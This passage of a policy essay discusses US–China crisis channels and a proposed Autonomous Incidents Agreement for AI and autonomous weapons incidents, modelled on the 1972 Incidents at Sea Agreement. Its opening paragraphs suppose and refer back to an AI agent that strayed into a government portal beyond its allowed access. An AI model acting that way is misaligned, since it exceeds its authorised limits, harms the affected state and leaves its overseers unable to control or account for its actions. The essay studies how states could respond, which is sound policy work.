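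A channel, like the hotline of 1963, can pass on only what the sender knows. Suppose that in June OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese government portal instead, and that Chinese officials had noticed within ten days. Beijing uses the channel to ask Washington whether the intruder is American. Washington asks its AI companies. OpenAI, which might not find the incident until August, honestly says it knows of nothing, and Washington passes this on to Beijing. When the company finds the record six weeks later, the earlier denial looks like a lie.

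Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Australian case, if OpenAI had told the government on 12 August and the message had gone straight to the prime minister's office, the office would have known 38 days sooner. Reporting rules would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because that delay was in detecting the incident. The company was going back over billions of test and training runs, and Information Age reports that it later put its spending on the search for such incidents at more than $500,000 a day.

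Given several days and a working channel, the two states could do much more than exchange assurances. The state whose agent had strayed could stop it, hand over records from computers the agent had no access to, let the other side's specialists question the developers, and offer compensation. These steps would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, but they would harm a deliberate attacker far more than a denial would, because it would be giving away its tools and methods.

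### Rules agreed before the encounter

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and avoid simulating an attack by pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. It did not limit the number of ships or forbid shadowing. The navies gave notice of dangerous exercises, reported collisions through their attachés and met every year to review what had gone wrong.

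Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. It would create a forum where states share information about military systems that use machine learning, to reduce the risk that an accident involving one escalates. He suggests it could build on the talks China and the United States already hold about incidents at sea. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries met in November to review their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and that a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month.

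A forum alone would do little during an encounter. But the 1972 agreement also contained rules of conduct, and programmers could build similar rules into a weapon's software, where they would work as fast as the weapon does. In Deeks's last scenario, the two states could have agreed that their vehicles would keep a minimum distance, that none would treat jamming alone as hostile, or that none would answer a warning shot with a missile. Any one of these rules would have saved A's vehicles without the two states having to call each other.

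| | Within minutes | Within days |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | It could carry a warning about a fault that the sender already knows of, if people with authority are on duty at both ends | The two sides could exchange records, question developers and agree on compensation |
| Autonomous Incidents Agreement | It could prevent or slow an exchange, but only through rules already in the machines' settings | Officers who already know each other could establish which system fired and why, and change the rules |

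The agreement could help even if neither side fully trusted the other, because a breach would help commanders judge whether someone had ordered it. If vehicles that had kept their distance for two years suddenly closed in on several ships at once, commanders would have better grounds to suspect an order than if there had never been a rule. A single vehicle that strayed would look more like a fault. An attacker could exploit this by breaking the rule with one vehicle at a time, but would give up most of the advantage of surprise.

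Checking compliance would be harder than it was in 1972. A Soviet captain could see whether an American gun was pointing at him, but an outside observer can't see how much evidence a vehicle needs before it fires. A software update can also change that threshold overnight. Rules about observable behavior, such as distance, sonar use and the direction of a launcher, would therefore be easier to enforce than rules about how the software reaches a decision.
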